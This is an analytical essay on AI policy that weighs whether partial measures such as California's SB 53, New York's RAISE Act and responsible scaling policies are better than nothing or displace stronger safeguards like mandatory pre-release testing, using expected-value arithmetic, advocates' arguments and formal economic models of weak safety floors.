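# Partial AI Regulation: When It Is Better than Nothing and When It Displaces Stronger Safeguards

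## What the argument claims and what would refute it

In AI policy, a partial measure is a rule, pledge or programme whose supporters accept that it covers only part of the risk it addresses. Examples include a company's public promise to test its models, a law that obliges companies to publish their safety plans, and a statute about one kind of harm. Supporters usually defend such measures as better than nothing. Critics reply that a partial measure can take the place of a stronger safeguard, such as mandatory testing before release, licensing or enforceable limits on development. The two sides often agree on how little the measure does but disagree about what would happen without it.

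A legislator may have to choose between a disclosure law that has the votes now and a mandatory testing law that doesn't, or doesn't yet. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is a disclosure law. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Mandatory testing would go much further. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

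Congress faces a less tidy version of this choice in December 2026. SAFE is one of three serious bills on the most capable AI models, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. It is unclear which bill has the best prospects. SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. The Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act is not formally on the revised version. The claim that only the weakest bill can pass is a forecast, and much of the argument depends on forecasts like it.

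### The premises

Written out in full, the "better than nothing" argument has three premises:

1. The alternative to the partial measure is nothing.
2. The measure does no harm itself.
3. The measure does not lower the chance of a stronger safeguard.

If all of them hold, even a very small benefit is enough to justify the measure.

"Nothing" can mean no law ever or no law this year. If a testing law will never pass, a disclosure law cannot endanger it, and any measure that does some good is worth having. If a testing law could still pass in a later year, the legislator is comparing a disclosure law now with some chance of a testing law later, and it matters a great deal how passing the first would affect the chance of the second. A testing bill's failure this session shows only that the alternative is no law this year.

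Syracuse University's *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (2025) contains a candid version of the argument. Professor Ekbia, quoted there, faults SB 53 for its lack of accountability, because it relies on the consciences of individual whistleblowers when it could have made companies liable. He would prefer the federal government to lead, but since it does not, he regards state legislation as the next best option. He can hold that view without thinking the law adequate.

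The "better than nothing" argument resembles a fallacy called the politician's syllogism, which two civil servants voiced in the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* in 1988: something must be done; this is something; so this must be done. The conclusion does not follow, because the premises leave open whether the measure is worth taking. A legislator could use the same reasoning to pass a useless or harmful law. The "better than nothing" argument compares the measure with an alternative, and its conclusion follows from its premises, so a critic has to deny one of the premises.

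If a testing law could pass next year, then the alternative to the disclosure law is not nothing. If the disclosure law would burden companies without making models safer, or make some companies less careful, then it does harm. If legislators would consider AI dealt with once they had passed the disclosure law, then it reduces the chance of a testing law. Each of these objections contradicts a premise of the argument. The most common complaint, that the law is too weak, doesn't contradict any of them, and supporters concede it at the outset.

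### The decision rule

A little arithmetic shows how much each objection has to establish. Let nothing be worth 0, the partial measure *w* and the stronger safeguard *S*, where *S* is larger than *w*. Let p₀ be the chance of getting the stronger safeguard without the partial measure, and p₁ the chance of getting it with the partial measure in place. If the stronger safeguard arrives, it supersedes the partial measure. If it never arrives, the partial measure stays. The partial measure is then worth adopting when

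(1 − p₁)*w* + p₁*S* > p₀*S*.

The left side is the expected value of adopting the measure, and the right side is the expected value of holding out. Solving for p₁ gives a break-even point of (p₀*S* − *w*) / (*S* − *w*).

Suppose the disclosure law is worth 5, the testing law is worth 100, and the testing law has a 20% chance of passing if the legislator holds out. Holding out is then worth 20. If adopting the disclosure law leaves the chance at 20%, adopting it is worth 24. If it acts as a stepping stone and raises the chance to 25%, adopting it is worth 28.75. If it halves the chance to 10%, adopting it is worth 14.5. Adopting it is worse than holding out if p₁, the testing law's chance of passing after adoption, is below about 15.8%.

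Suppose the testing law had only a 3% chance to begin with. Holding out is then worth 3, less than the 5 that the disclosure law is worth by itself. The legislator should vote for the disclosure law even if passing it leaves the testing law no chance.

| Chance of the testing law if the legislator holds out (p₀) | Lowest chance with the disclosure law at which adopting it still breaks even | Fall in the chance that the legislator can accept |
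|---|---|---|
| 3% | None: worth adopting even at 0% | All 3 points |
| 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 15.8% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 47.4% | 2.6 points |

A critic who shows that a disclosure law lowers the chance of a testing law has refuted a premise, but the case for voting for the disclosure law may survive. To refute that case, the critic must also show that the testing law had a real chance and that the expected loss from lowering that chance exceeds the disclosure law's own benefit. Supporters, in turn, must show more than that the strong bill will probably fail. With these values, a strong bill with a 20% chance of passing will probably fail, but that chance is still worth four times as much as the disclosure law.

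The result depends heavily on the ratio of *S* to *w*. A legislator can ignore displacement only when p₀ is below *w*/*S*, which is 5% in the example. Someone who believes that only the stronger safeguard would prevent a catastrophe might set *S* at 1,000 and leave *w* at 5, which lowers the cut-off to 0.5%. If p₀ is 3%, the disclosure law can then reduce the chance of the stronger safeguard by only about half a percentage point before it does net harm. Two people who agree on every political forecast can still vote differently if they disagree about how much more the stronger safeguard would achieve.

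The rule also allows for cases in which losing the stronger law does little harm. *S* has to be net of the stronger law's costs, so a substitute that costs less can be better overall. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of corporate self-regulation, acknowledges that crowding out public rules might sometimes raise welfare, because self-regulation can cost less to run. It also cautions that the gains may be smaller than those from government regulation and that they depend on companies taking real action.

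### When time is short

The formula does not account for timing. A partial measure might delay a testing law without changing its chance of passing, which matters little if the danger is spread over decades but a lot if it falls in the next few years.

If the same values are spread evenly over five years, the testing law is worth 20 for each year in force and the disclosure law 1. Without the disclosure law, there is a 20% chance that the testing law takes effect in a year and gives four years of protection, so holding out is worth 16. If passing the disclosure law leaves that chance at 20% but delays the testing law by one year, passing it is worth 16.4, slightly better than holding out. With a two-year delay, it is worth 12.6. The break-even delay is about thirteen months. If the same total values are spread over twenty years, the break-even delay is more than four years.

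*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) gives some theoretical reason to expect delay. It models how regulators, activists and companies interact, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

A partial measure can also be the better choice when time is short, because strong laws are often slow to take effect. SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months, which they call its biggest problem. On a five-year horizon, that is three-tenths of the time available. A disclosure law that took effect immediately would provide some protection during the wait, as long as it didn't delay the stronger measures further.

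### Displacement, backfire and ineffectiveness

Critics of weak rules tend to run together three different failures.

Displacement happens when a partial measure causes legislators to abandon, weaken or delay a stronger safeguard. This can happen even if the measure works exactly as its drafters intended. In the formula, displacement makes p₁ lower than p₀, or makes *S* smaller if the stronger law passes in a weakened form.

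A measure backfires when it directly makes AI systems less safe, whatever happens to later laws. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show in a formal model that this can happen when a weak rule binds only the firms that adapt a general-purpose model. A measure that backfires has a negative *w*. If *w* is −5, the measure would have to raise the chance of the testing law from 20% to nearly 24% to be worth adopting.

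A measure is simply ineffective if it changes nothing, so that *w* is about 0. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes close to making this charge. It points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safety commitments, so a company could publish a policy of doing essentially nothing, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. This argument concerns what the text permits and does not establish that companies have behaved this way. The duty to report incidents may also have some value even if the published policies require nothing of substance. If the charge is right, though, the law has no benefit to offset any displacement, so even a small fall in the chance of a testing law makes it a mistake. If there is no displacement either, an ineffective law wastes only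 the effort of passing it.

Partial regulation can displace stronger safeguards in several ways, some much easier to observe than others. The most visible is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits. It adds that, according to a November summary, the revised bill would keep state laws that protect people more. The sponsors of SAFE also promise a federal minimum that states may exceed, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

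A weak rule can also reduce public demand for a strong one, since voters and activists may stop pressing once they see something in place. Companies can bring this about on purpose. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra argues that firms may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary. Another route, perhaps a common one, is that partial measures take up attention and staff time. A legislative aide who spends a year on a disclosure bill can't spend that year on a testing bill, although signing a letter of support takes almost no time. Finally, people may overestimate how much protection the partial measure gives. An official who takes published safety plans as proof of safety may not see the need for testing, but one who knows that a disclosure law tests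 nothing still will.

### The counterfactual problem

Suppose Congress passes a disclosure law in 2027 and has passed nothing stronger by 2032. Critics will say the law used up the political will for stronger rules. Supporters will say there was never enough will for anything more, and that without the law the country would have had nothing. The events fit both accounts equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe.

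Counting cases does not solve the problem, because legislators do not pass weak laws at random. Suppose there are a hundred legislatures, and disclosure laws have no effect on later legislation. In fifty of them, a testing law has a 40% chance of passing, and the legislators hold out for it. In the other fifty, it has a 4% chance, and they settle for a disclosure law. On average, the first group will pass twenty testing laws and the second group two. An observer who knew only these totals would wrongly conclude that disclosure laws make testing laws less likely to pass.

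It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a weak law with bringing about a stronger one. Public alarm about AI may lead a legislature to pass a weak law one year and a strong law three years later, even if the first law did nothing to bring about the second.

Researchers can use formal models to work out which assumptions produce displacement or backfire, and so show that the mechanism is coherent. They cannot use these models to determine how often those assumptions hold, or the value of p₁ for a particular bill.

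Experiments come closest to showing the counterfactual, because the researcher decides who hears about the weak measure. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials on voluntary environmental programmes, and found that relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This is good evidence that weak measures can reduce public demand for stricter ones, at least in environmental policy. It is weaker evidence that they prevent stricter laws, because a fall in support for a rule may not decide whether a legislature passes it.

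Statistical studies of other industries follow real companies over years and can measure whether those that join a voluntary programme behave better than those that don't. But companies choose whether to join, and cleaner ones may be more likely to, so it is hard to tell whether the programme caused any difference. Historical cases can reveal motives, for instance when a legislator's papers show that he or she voted against a strict bill because a weaker scheme existed. But there are few such cases, and researchers can pick the ones that suit their argument.

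Interpreting legal texts requires the least inference. If a federal statute forbids states to require audits, it rules out state audit laws by its own terms, and the only open question is whether any state would otherwise have passed one. The record of AI policy is directly relevant, but it is short, and the effects of pledges and laws are hard to separate from those of new models, accidents and elections in the same period. Any of these might have changed what legislators were willing to do.

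## The dispute among AI policy advocates

AI policy advocates have had to choose which bills to back without good evidence of how partial measures affect later laws. Most want binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They disagree about which weaker laws to accept in the meantime and how much time to spend on them.

### Where advocates should put their effort

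In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Every AI law now in force is weak by that standard, but he is glad when weak laws pass.

He expects them to give little direct protection. Mandatory testing, for instance, has only a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault. Most of the value he sees is indirect. If companies must publish their safety tests and whistleblowers have legal protection, alarming behaviour by AI systems is more likely to come to light, and a frightening enough episode might move governments to halt development. A future ban would also need officials who know which companies can build advanced AI, so any monitoring that starts now would be useful later. Finally, a weak law might make politicians more willing to pass a strong one. (The public, he thinks, already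 supports strong rules.)

He is least sure of this last benefit. A weak law might instead produce what he calls regulation fatigue, where people point to the existing rules and ask why they need more. The research he reviewed didn't settle which effect is larger. He also notices that a law obliging companies to follow their own published safety frameworks gives them a perverse incentive to publish frameworks that commit them to nothing.

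His conclusion depends mostly on how much of advocates' time a bill takes. Endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a similar law in New York, took almost no time and did not set back a stronger bill, because neither measure was competing with one. But he would rather spend months of campaigning on strong rules.

The point about SB 53 and RAISE is good but limited. It rules out a contest between two bills for the same votes, but not fatigue, which would appear only when a stronger bill came along. Both measures also competed with stronger versions of themselves. Brundage (2026) writes in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that industry lobbying watered both down a lot.

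Dickens's preference for working on strong rules can hold even if campaigning does much less to raise their chance of passing. In the earlier example, a disclosure law is worth 5 and a testing law 100, so an hour of campaigning that raises the testing law's chance by a twentieth of a percentage point does as much good as an hour that raises the disclosure law's chance by a full point. But campaigning for a bill that nobody will bring to a vote may not raise its chance at all. Dickens says that his arguments are far from definitive, and that a person's own situation probably matters more than the abstract comparison.

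Brundage, who founded the AI auditing organisation AVERI, criticises the existing laws just as harshly but is more willing to compromise. In late 2024 he called for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. In early 2026 he repeated the complaint that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, and added that RAISE would only require a detailed policy and that nobody outside a company has to check whether the company follows its policy. He still advises policymakers to build on those two laws in the states and to seek a federal compromise before the November 2026 elections. He thinks so little time is left that the realistic aim is to deal with most of the risk quickly and accept that much else will go wrong.

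### Taking what can pass

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib addresses a different group, people who want targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk but oppose the bills that contain them. He names Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, all of whom he admires.

Frazier objected that RAISE's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that the state's attorney general had limited resources and would use them badly. Frazier also argued that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague, and that there might not be enough independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar complaints about SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic harm. They also worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's. All three writers supported a ban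 on state AI laws, expecting a uniform federal regime.

These critics were asking legislators to give up RAISE, a bill they already had, for the chance of a better-drafted law. That law might turn out stricter or laxer than RAISE, so the critics were not defending a stronger safeguard against a weaker one.

Salib replies that most of their objections would rule out any statute, since every law contains some vague words and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks the two bills handled the more specific worries rather well. Both applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, barred private lawsuits, and let companies choose their own precautions. He also argues that RAISE could not create a confusing patchwork of state laws, because no state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk. Other states might copy RAISE, and if a patchwork did develop, Congress could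 override it then. He thinks it makes sense to reject such a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to believe that Congress will offer it. He saw few descriptions of a better bill and little reason to expect one from Congress.

He was sure that Congress wouldn't, at least for years, because the Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety regulation. Eighteen months later, Congress has enacted none of the three frontier AI bills before it, so his forecast has held for legislation. The administration's attitude changed sooner. By June 2026, Amodei was welcoming a Trump executive order that moved towards a greater role for government in AI (*Policy on the AI Exponential*).

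Salib's advice doesn't depend much on that forecast, however, because passing RAISE left Congress free to pass something better at any time. His argument is incomplete because he doesn't consider whether a state law might make Congress, or the state itself, less inclined to pass a better one.

Advocates faced a harder version of the same choice with SB 1047, which legislators weakened just before the final votes. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, and no longer created a new agency to monitor compliance. It required companies to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not be harmful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the changes broke his heart, but in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (2024), he urged the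 governor to sign.

His legal argument drew on Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, who had told him that the ordinary duty of care already applied to AI developers, but that the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. A statute would make developers aware of the duty. His political argument was that if the bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win, and nobody would bother to try again.

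After the governor vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with SB 53, which required less. Marcus may have been right that a defeat would damage later efforts. It is also possible that California would not have accepted a law much stronger than SB 53 in either year.

Marcus acknowledged the opposite danger, quoting Wiener's own warning that, if SB 1047 passed, legislators would be tempted to say "Great, AI has been taken care of". He proposed supporting the bill while saying loudly that it covered only a small part of the problem. That might work for readers of his newsletter, but a busy legislator may not remember the caveat two years later.

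### When a weak law closes the door

In June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for regulation centred on transparency in the *New York Times*. Three researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of the AI industry, thought this proposal posed its own danger, and wrote in the subtitle of their article that weak regulation is as bad as none.

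In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) describe disclosure rules as necessary and urgent, but they fear a federal statute that requires disclosure and bars states from requiring more. Companies could then say they are regulated and carry on as before. They cite as a precedent Washington State's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support when many advocates wanted a ban on police use. They also doubt that the industry's support for regulation lasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later was lobbying against what they call a minor safety provision in SB 1047.

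Their fear of preemption is well founded, but it applies only to a statute that bars state rules. In a state about to pass stricter rules, such a statute could be worse than no law. They offer less support for their other charge, that weak rules make the industry look legitimate, and it would count against any disclosure law, including a state one. The Washington case suggests that a company may back a weak law to avoid a strong one, but it doesn't show that the legislature would otherwise have passed the ban.

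Salib disagrees sharply with Brennan and colleagues on many questions. He distrusts most AI regulation, while they want antitrust enforcement, limits on the use of personal data and outright bans on the worst systems. Yet in the same month they all opposed the ban on state laws, which was the main dispute at the time. The weak law Salib defended left other governments free to go further, unlike the one Brennan and colleagues feared.

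A year later, Amodei went well beyond disclosure and proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He said Anthropic had been more restrained earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a binding law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Transparency, he argued, would provide the evidence for a better law.

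Amodei, at least, did not treat disclosure as the final step. This only partly answers AI Now's worry about what a statute might lock in. If Congress had passed a disclosure law in 2025 that also banned stricter state rules, that law would have remained in force after Amodei changed his position.

Dario Amodei's strategy has also drawn criticism from people who share his fears. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a response to an earlier essay of his, called the strategy a gamble that Congress would act once it had more evidence. It argued that if the dangers were as near as he believed, Anthropic should have worked to create the political will for strong rules instead of settling for federal transparency legislation. Amodei now concedes some of this. He worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, but he does not concede that anyone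 could have written a good binding law in 2024.

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

Advocates had already argued over many of the same questions in the autumn of 2023, when the partial measure was a set of company promises. A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is an early form of safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it as a statement of how capable an AI system the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the company's first version to 19 September 2023, and METR published its general proposal a week later. Governments were about to meet at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit, and both sides cared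 a great deal about what officials would think of the idea.

The main defenders of responsible scaling policies did not think company promises were enough. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, expected that some companies would never adopt the policies and that oversight would be inadequate. He supported them partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely by showing regulators what companies could already do, building up the necessary procedures and experience, and establishing that serious precautions might be needed. He was also clearer than most people in the dispute about what would change his mind, saying he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

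*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) proposed that companies first promise to stop scaling up their models at certain levels of capability until they met certain safety targets. Governments would then turn the promises into law, and later add tests of whether developers understood their models well enough to rule out hidden dangers. Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a standard and 20% are ignoring it. He also argued that visible success tends to bring advocates more political influence, so they need not save their influence for one decisive fight. In his view, companies would agree more readily to limits on future models than to limits on the ones they were selling.

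Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce one that left out some countries or let new hardware keep accumulating. He thought an RSP could win over people who considered the dangers distant or small, since it required a pause only if the dangers appeared.

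Karnofsky also considered the risk that governments would treat RSPs as sufficient, which seemed low to him. He reasoned that if there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted, legislators would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If there was not, having conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit. This argument works if political support is fixed, but his critics believed that RSPs would reduce it.

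The supporters disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, and Karnofsky was married to the company's president.

The most detailed criticism came from Siméon Campos, who had been working on technical standards for AI. Campos (2023), writing as simeon_c in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared RSPs with established practice in dangerous industries. A nuclear regulator sets an acceptable probability of an accident and requires the operator to show that the plant stays below it. RSPs set no such figure. They listed worrying capabilities and described some outcomes as "unlikely" without specifying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. METR's version also allowed a company to continue if it judged that less careful rivals posed a greater danger, and Campos pointed out that every company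 considers itself more careful than its rivals.

He expected officials to miss these details, companies to lobby for the weaker kind of policy, and governments to adopt it because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress. He also doubted the promise to start small and tighten later, and asked for an example from any industry in which that had happened within five years. Aviation rules had tightened this way, but over decades and after many crashes. As a modest remedy, he suggested that companies rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", say prominently that they were not a model for legislation, and point to the rules that would be sufficient.

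In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that people who privately wanted AI development to stop were praising RSPs because a halt seemed infeasible, and that this praise was why it seemed infeasible. They said Amodei had used his company's RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also accused supporters of lying by keeping quiet about wanting a halt. One commenter replied that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign honestly for $15, as long as they don't hide the preference for $20. In a comment on the post, Christiano said he had never hidden his view that slower development would be safer. The minimum-wage reply addresses the accusation of dishonesty but not the objection to the supporters' tactics, because even an open campaign for $15 may make $20 look extreme.

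The critics had some success at Bletchley, if their own account is right. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* credits the group with ensuring that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies.

Both sides could cite later events in their favor. In early 2025, a commenter reviewing Hubinger's post on the forum LessWrong wrote that the plan looked worse than it had before. He saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80% of companies in the time available, and doubted that American law would enforce them. A year later, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led a rewrite of the company's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the new version dropped the commitment to pause.

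In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) reports that much of the most promising regulation that has passed, or come close to passing, consists of requiring companies to have something like a responsible scaling policy. But he doesn't think any legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause under set conditions. He concludes that, in the present climate, requiring what companies already do is much easier than requiring what no company does yet.

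Supporters can say that the promises became laws, and Campos can reply that the laws copied the weak version, as he predicted. Karnofsky thinks political will was lacking. If so, the RSP-like laws may be the best anyone could have got, but RSPs may themselves have helped to keep political will low.

### Facts, values and timelines

Whether a stronger law will come anyway and whether a weak measure changes the chance of one are both factual questions. Christiano and Campos disagreed more about the effect of a weak measure than about how good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were. Campos thought "responsible" was a misleading word for a policy that left a 1% chance of catastrophe, and Christiano thought it was reasonable to object to the word when the remaining risk was a 1% chance of extinction.

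Some disagreements that look like differences of temperament are also about facts. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of cost to business, and believes that many small improvements add up. Dickens thinks that weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction by themselves. In the earlier formula, they disagree about the size of *w* relative to *S*, which depends on how dangerous AI systems turn out to be and how well modest precautions work against them.

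The dispute is partly about values, including which harms to prioritize. Brennan and colleagues put much of their emphasis on workplace surveillance and the market power of large companies, which a law about disasters that kill a hundred people does little to address. They could accept all of Salib's forecasts and still value his preferred bill much less than he does. Leahy and Alfour hold that people should publicly state their beliefs about grave matters even if doing so increases the danger, a position that evidence about political tactics can't refute.

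People who otherwise agree differ on timelines. Campos wrote that there would be too little time to revise a bad rule, and Hubinger replied in the comments that this was the real point of disagreement. He expected frequent new opportunities for legislation as AI's economic impact grew.

The better strategy can depend on how many opportunities to legislate remain. Suppose a legislature has a 10% chance of passing a testing law at each opportunity. Passing a disclosure law uses up the first opportunity but raises the chance at each later one to 15%. If there are only two opportunities before it is too late, holding out for a testing law gives a 19% chance of getting one, and taking the disclosure law first gives 15%. With three opportunities, the chances are about 27% and 28%. With five, they are 41% and 48%.

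Events so far have supported Hubinger's view on the number of opportunities. Since he wrote, California has considered one major bill and enacted another, New York has passed RAISE, and the three frontier AI bills have appeared in Congress. None of these opportunities has yet produced a law that requires testing before release.

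## Formal models of weak rules and later laws

Christiano and Campos disagreed about how companies and officials respond to a weak measure. To build a formal model, a researcher has to make such beliefs explicit by specifying who moves when and what each party wants, and can then work out what the parties will do. Economists and political scientists have used such models to show how weak rules can make products less safe, how voluntary restraint can prevent laws, and how pledges can make an industry safer.

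### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer and colleagues study a general-purpose developer that makes an AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a field such as healthcare or law. In the simplest version, the companies choose only how safe to make the model. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both. The developer then raises the model's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁, the level that reaches customers. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

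Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁. The developer gets a share δ of it and the specialist gets the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so the payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose that r is 4, the companies split revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it would earn, which is always 1 unit above the developer's level, β₀. The developer knows this, so it expects a payoff of 2(β₀ + 1) − β₀², which is highest when β₀ is 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 3.

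Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.4 for the specialist alone. If the developer stopped investing, it would earn 2.8 instead of its current 3, so it invests as before and the rule has no effect. With a floor of 1.8, the developer would earn 3.6 by investing nothing, so it stops. The specialist then pays for all 1.8 units, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.36, but it stays because it would get nothing by leaving.

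The developer always wanted the specialist to do more but could not compel it to. Without a rule, if the developer had stopped investing, the specialist would have gone only as far as 1. The floor guarantees 1.8, and the developer can rely on that even if it invests nothing.

| Floor on the specialist | Floor on the developer | Developer's safety level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
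|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 | None | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | None | 0.55 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe here. The drop is largest just above 1.5, where safety falls by a quarter. A floor of 3 raises safety to 3, but the developer does only enough to stop the specialist from leaving, and takes all the profit. If the floor is above 8, nobody makes the product.

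Adding a floor of 1 on the developer to the 1.8 floor on the specialist restores safety to 2, because the developer can no longer leave its work to the specialist. In this example, the developer's floor has to be above about 0.77 to prevent the backfire. If it were 0.5, the developer would invest exactly 0.5 and safety would stay at 1.8.

Floors on both companies can also increase both companies' profits. With floors of 1.5 and 3, safety is 3 and each company earns 3.75. The companies could not have reached this outcome through promises to invest more without a law to enforce them, because the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

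### When the backfire happens

A floor on the specialist can backfire only if it is lower than the level of safety the companies would reach without it, but high enough that the developer prefers to leave the work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-attribute game such a floor exists for any revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of harmful floors is usually wider when the developer's share is larger. In the example, harmful floors start at 1.9 if the developer gets a tenth of the revenue, 1.5 if it gets half, and about 1.2 if it gets nine-tenths.

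A safety floor can still backfire when the companies bargain over the split. In one case, the companies would reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and the regulator sets a floor of 0.49. Even when they choose the split that maximises their joint profit, safety falls to 0.49, a loss of only 2%. In simulations of 49,686 games, Laufer and colleagues found some floors that backfired under each of three standard bargaining rules.

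In the fuller version of the model, each company chooses the product's performance as well as its safety, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever the conflict between safety and performance is mild enough that each company would invest in both without regulation. If the companies would have spent nothing on safety, no floor can backfire. Floors on both companies can still backfire if the developer's is too low, but a floor on the developer alone never does. Suitable floors on both can again raise safety and both companies' profits, although the proof excludes some cases in which safety and performance strongly reinforce each other. In some of the simulations with a floor on the specialist alone, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

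These results depend on the assumption that the developer moves first and can count on the specialist to make up any shortfall in safety. Competition might weaken that assumption, because a specialist who could buy a safer model from a rival would have less reason to compensate for the first developer's lack of effort. Laufer and colleagues mostly analyse one developer and one specialist, and leave competition to later research. They also treat safety as a single quantity that the specialist can only add to, though they acknowledge evidence that adapting a model can make it less safe. They prove that harmful floors exist when costs rise with the square of effort, but do not estimate how common or damaging such floors would be in practice.

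The model is a warning about rules that cover the users of AI but place no duties on the companies that build the underlying models. It doesn't show that SB 53 makes AI less safe, because SB 53 applies to the large developers and sets no minimum level of safety. In the model, a safety minimum that applies only to specialists can backfire when it is at or a little below current practice. This is still worrying because Karnofsky found that legislators can most easily require what companies already do.

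### Restraint that keeps citizens from organising

A weak measure that improves safety can also displace a stronger law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed. If companies restrain themselves enough, the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth that time and money, and citizens do not organise.

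Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and organising for it would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so citizens don't organise. If organising cost 9, companies could prevent it by providing slightly more than 1. The harder it is for citizens to organise, the less companies need to provide to avoid the law.

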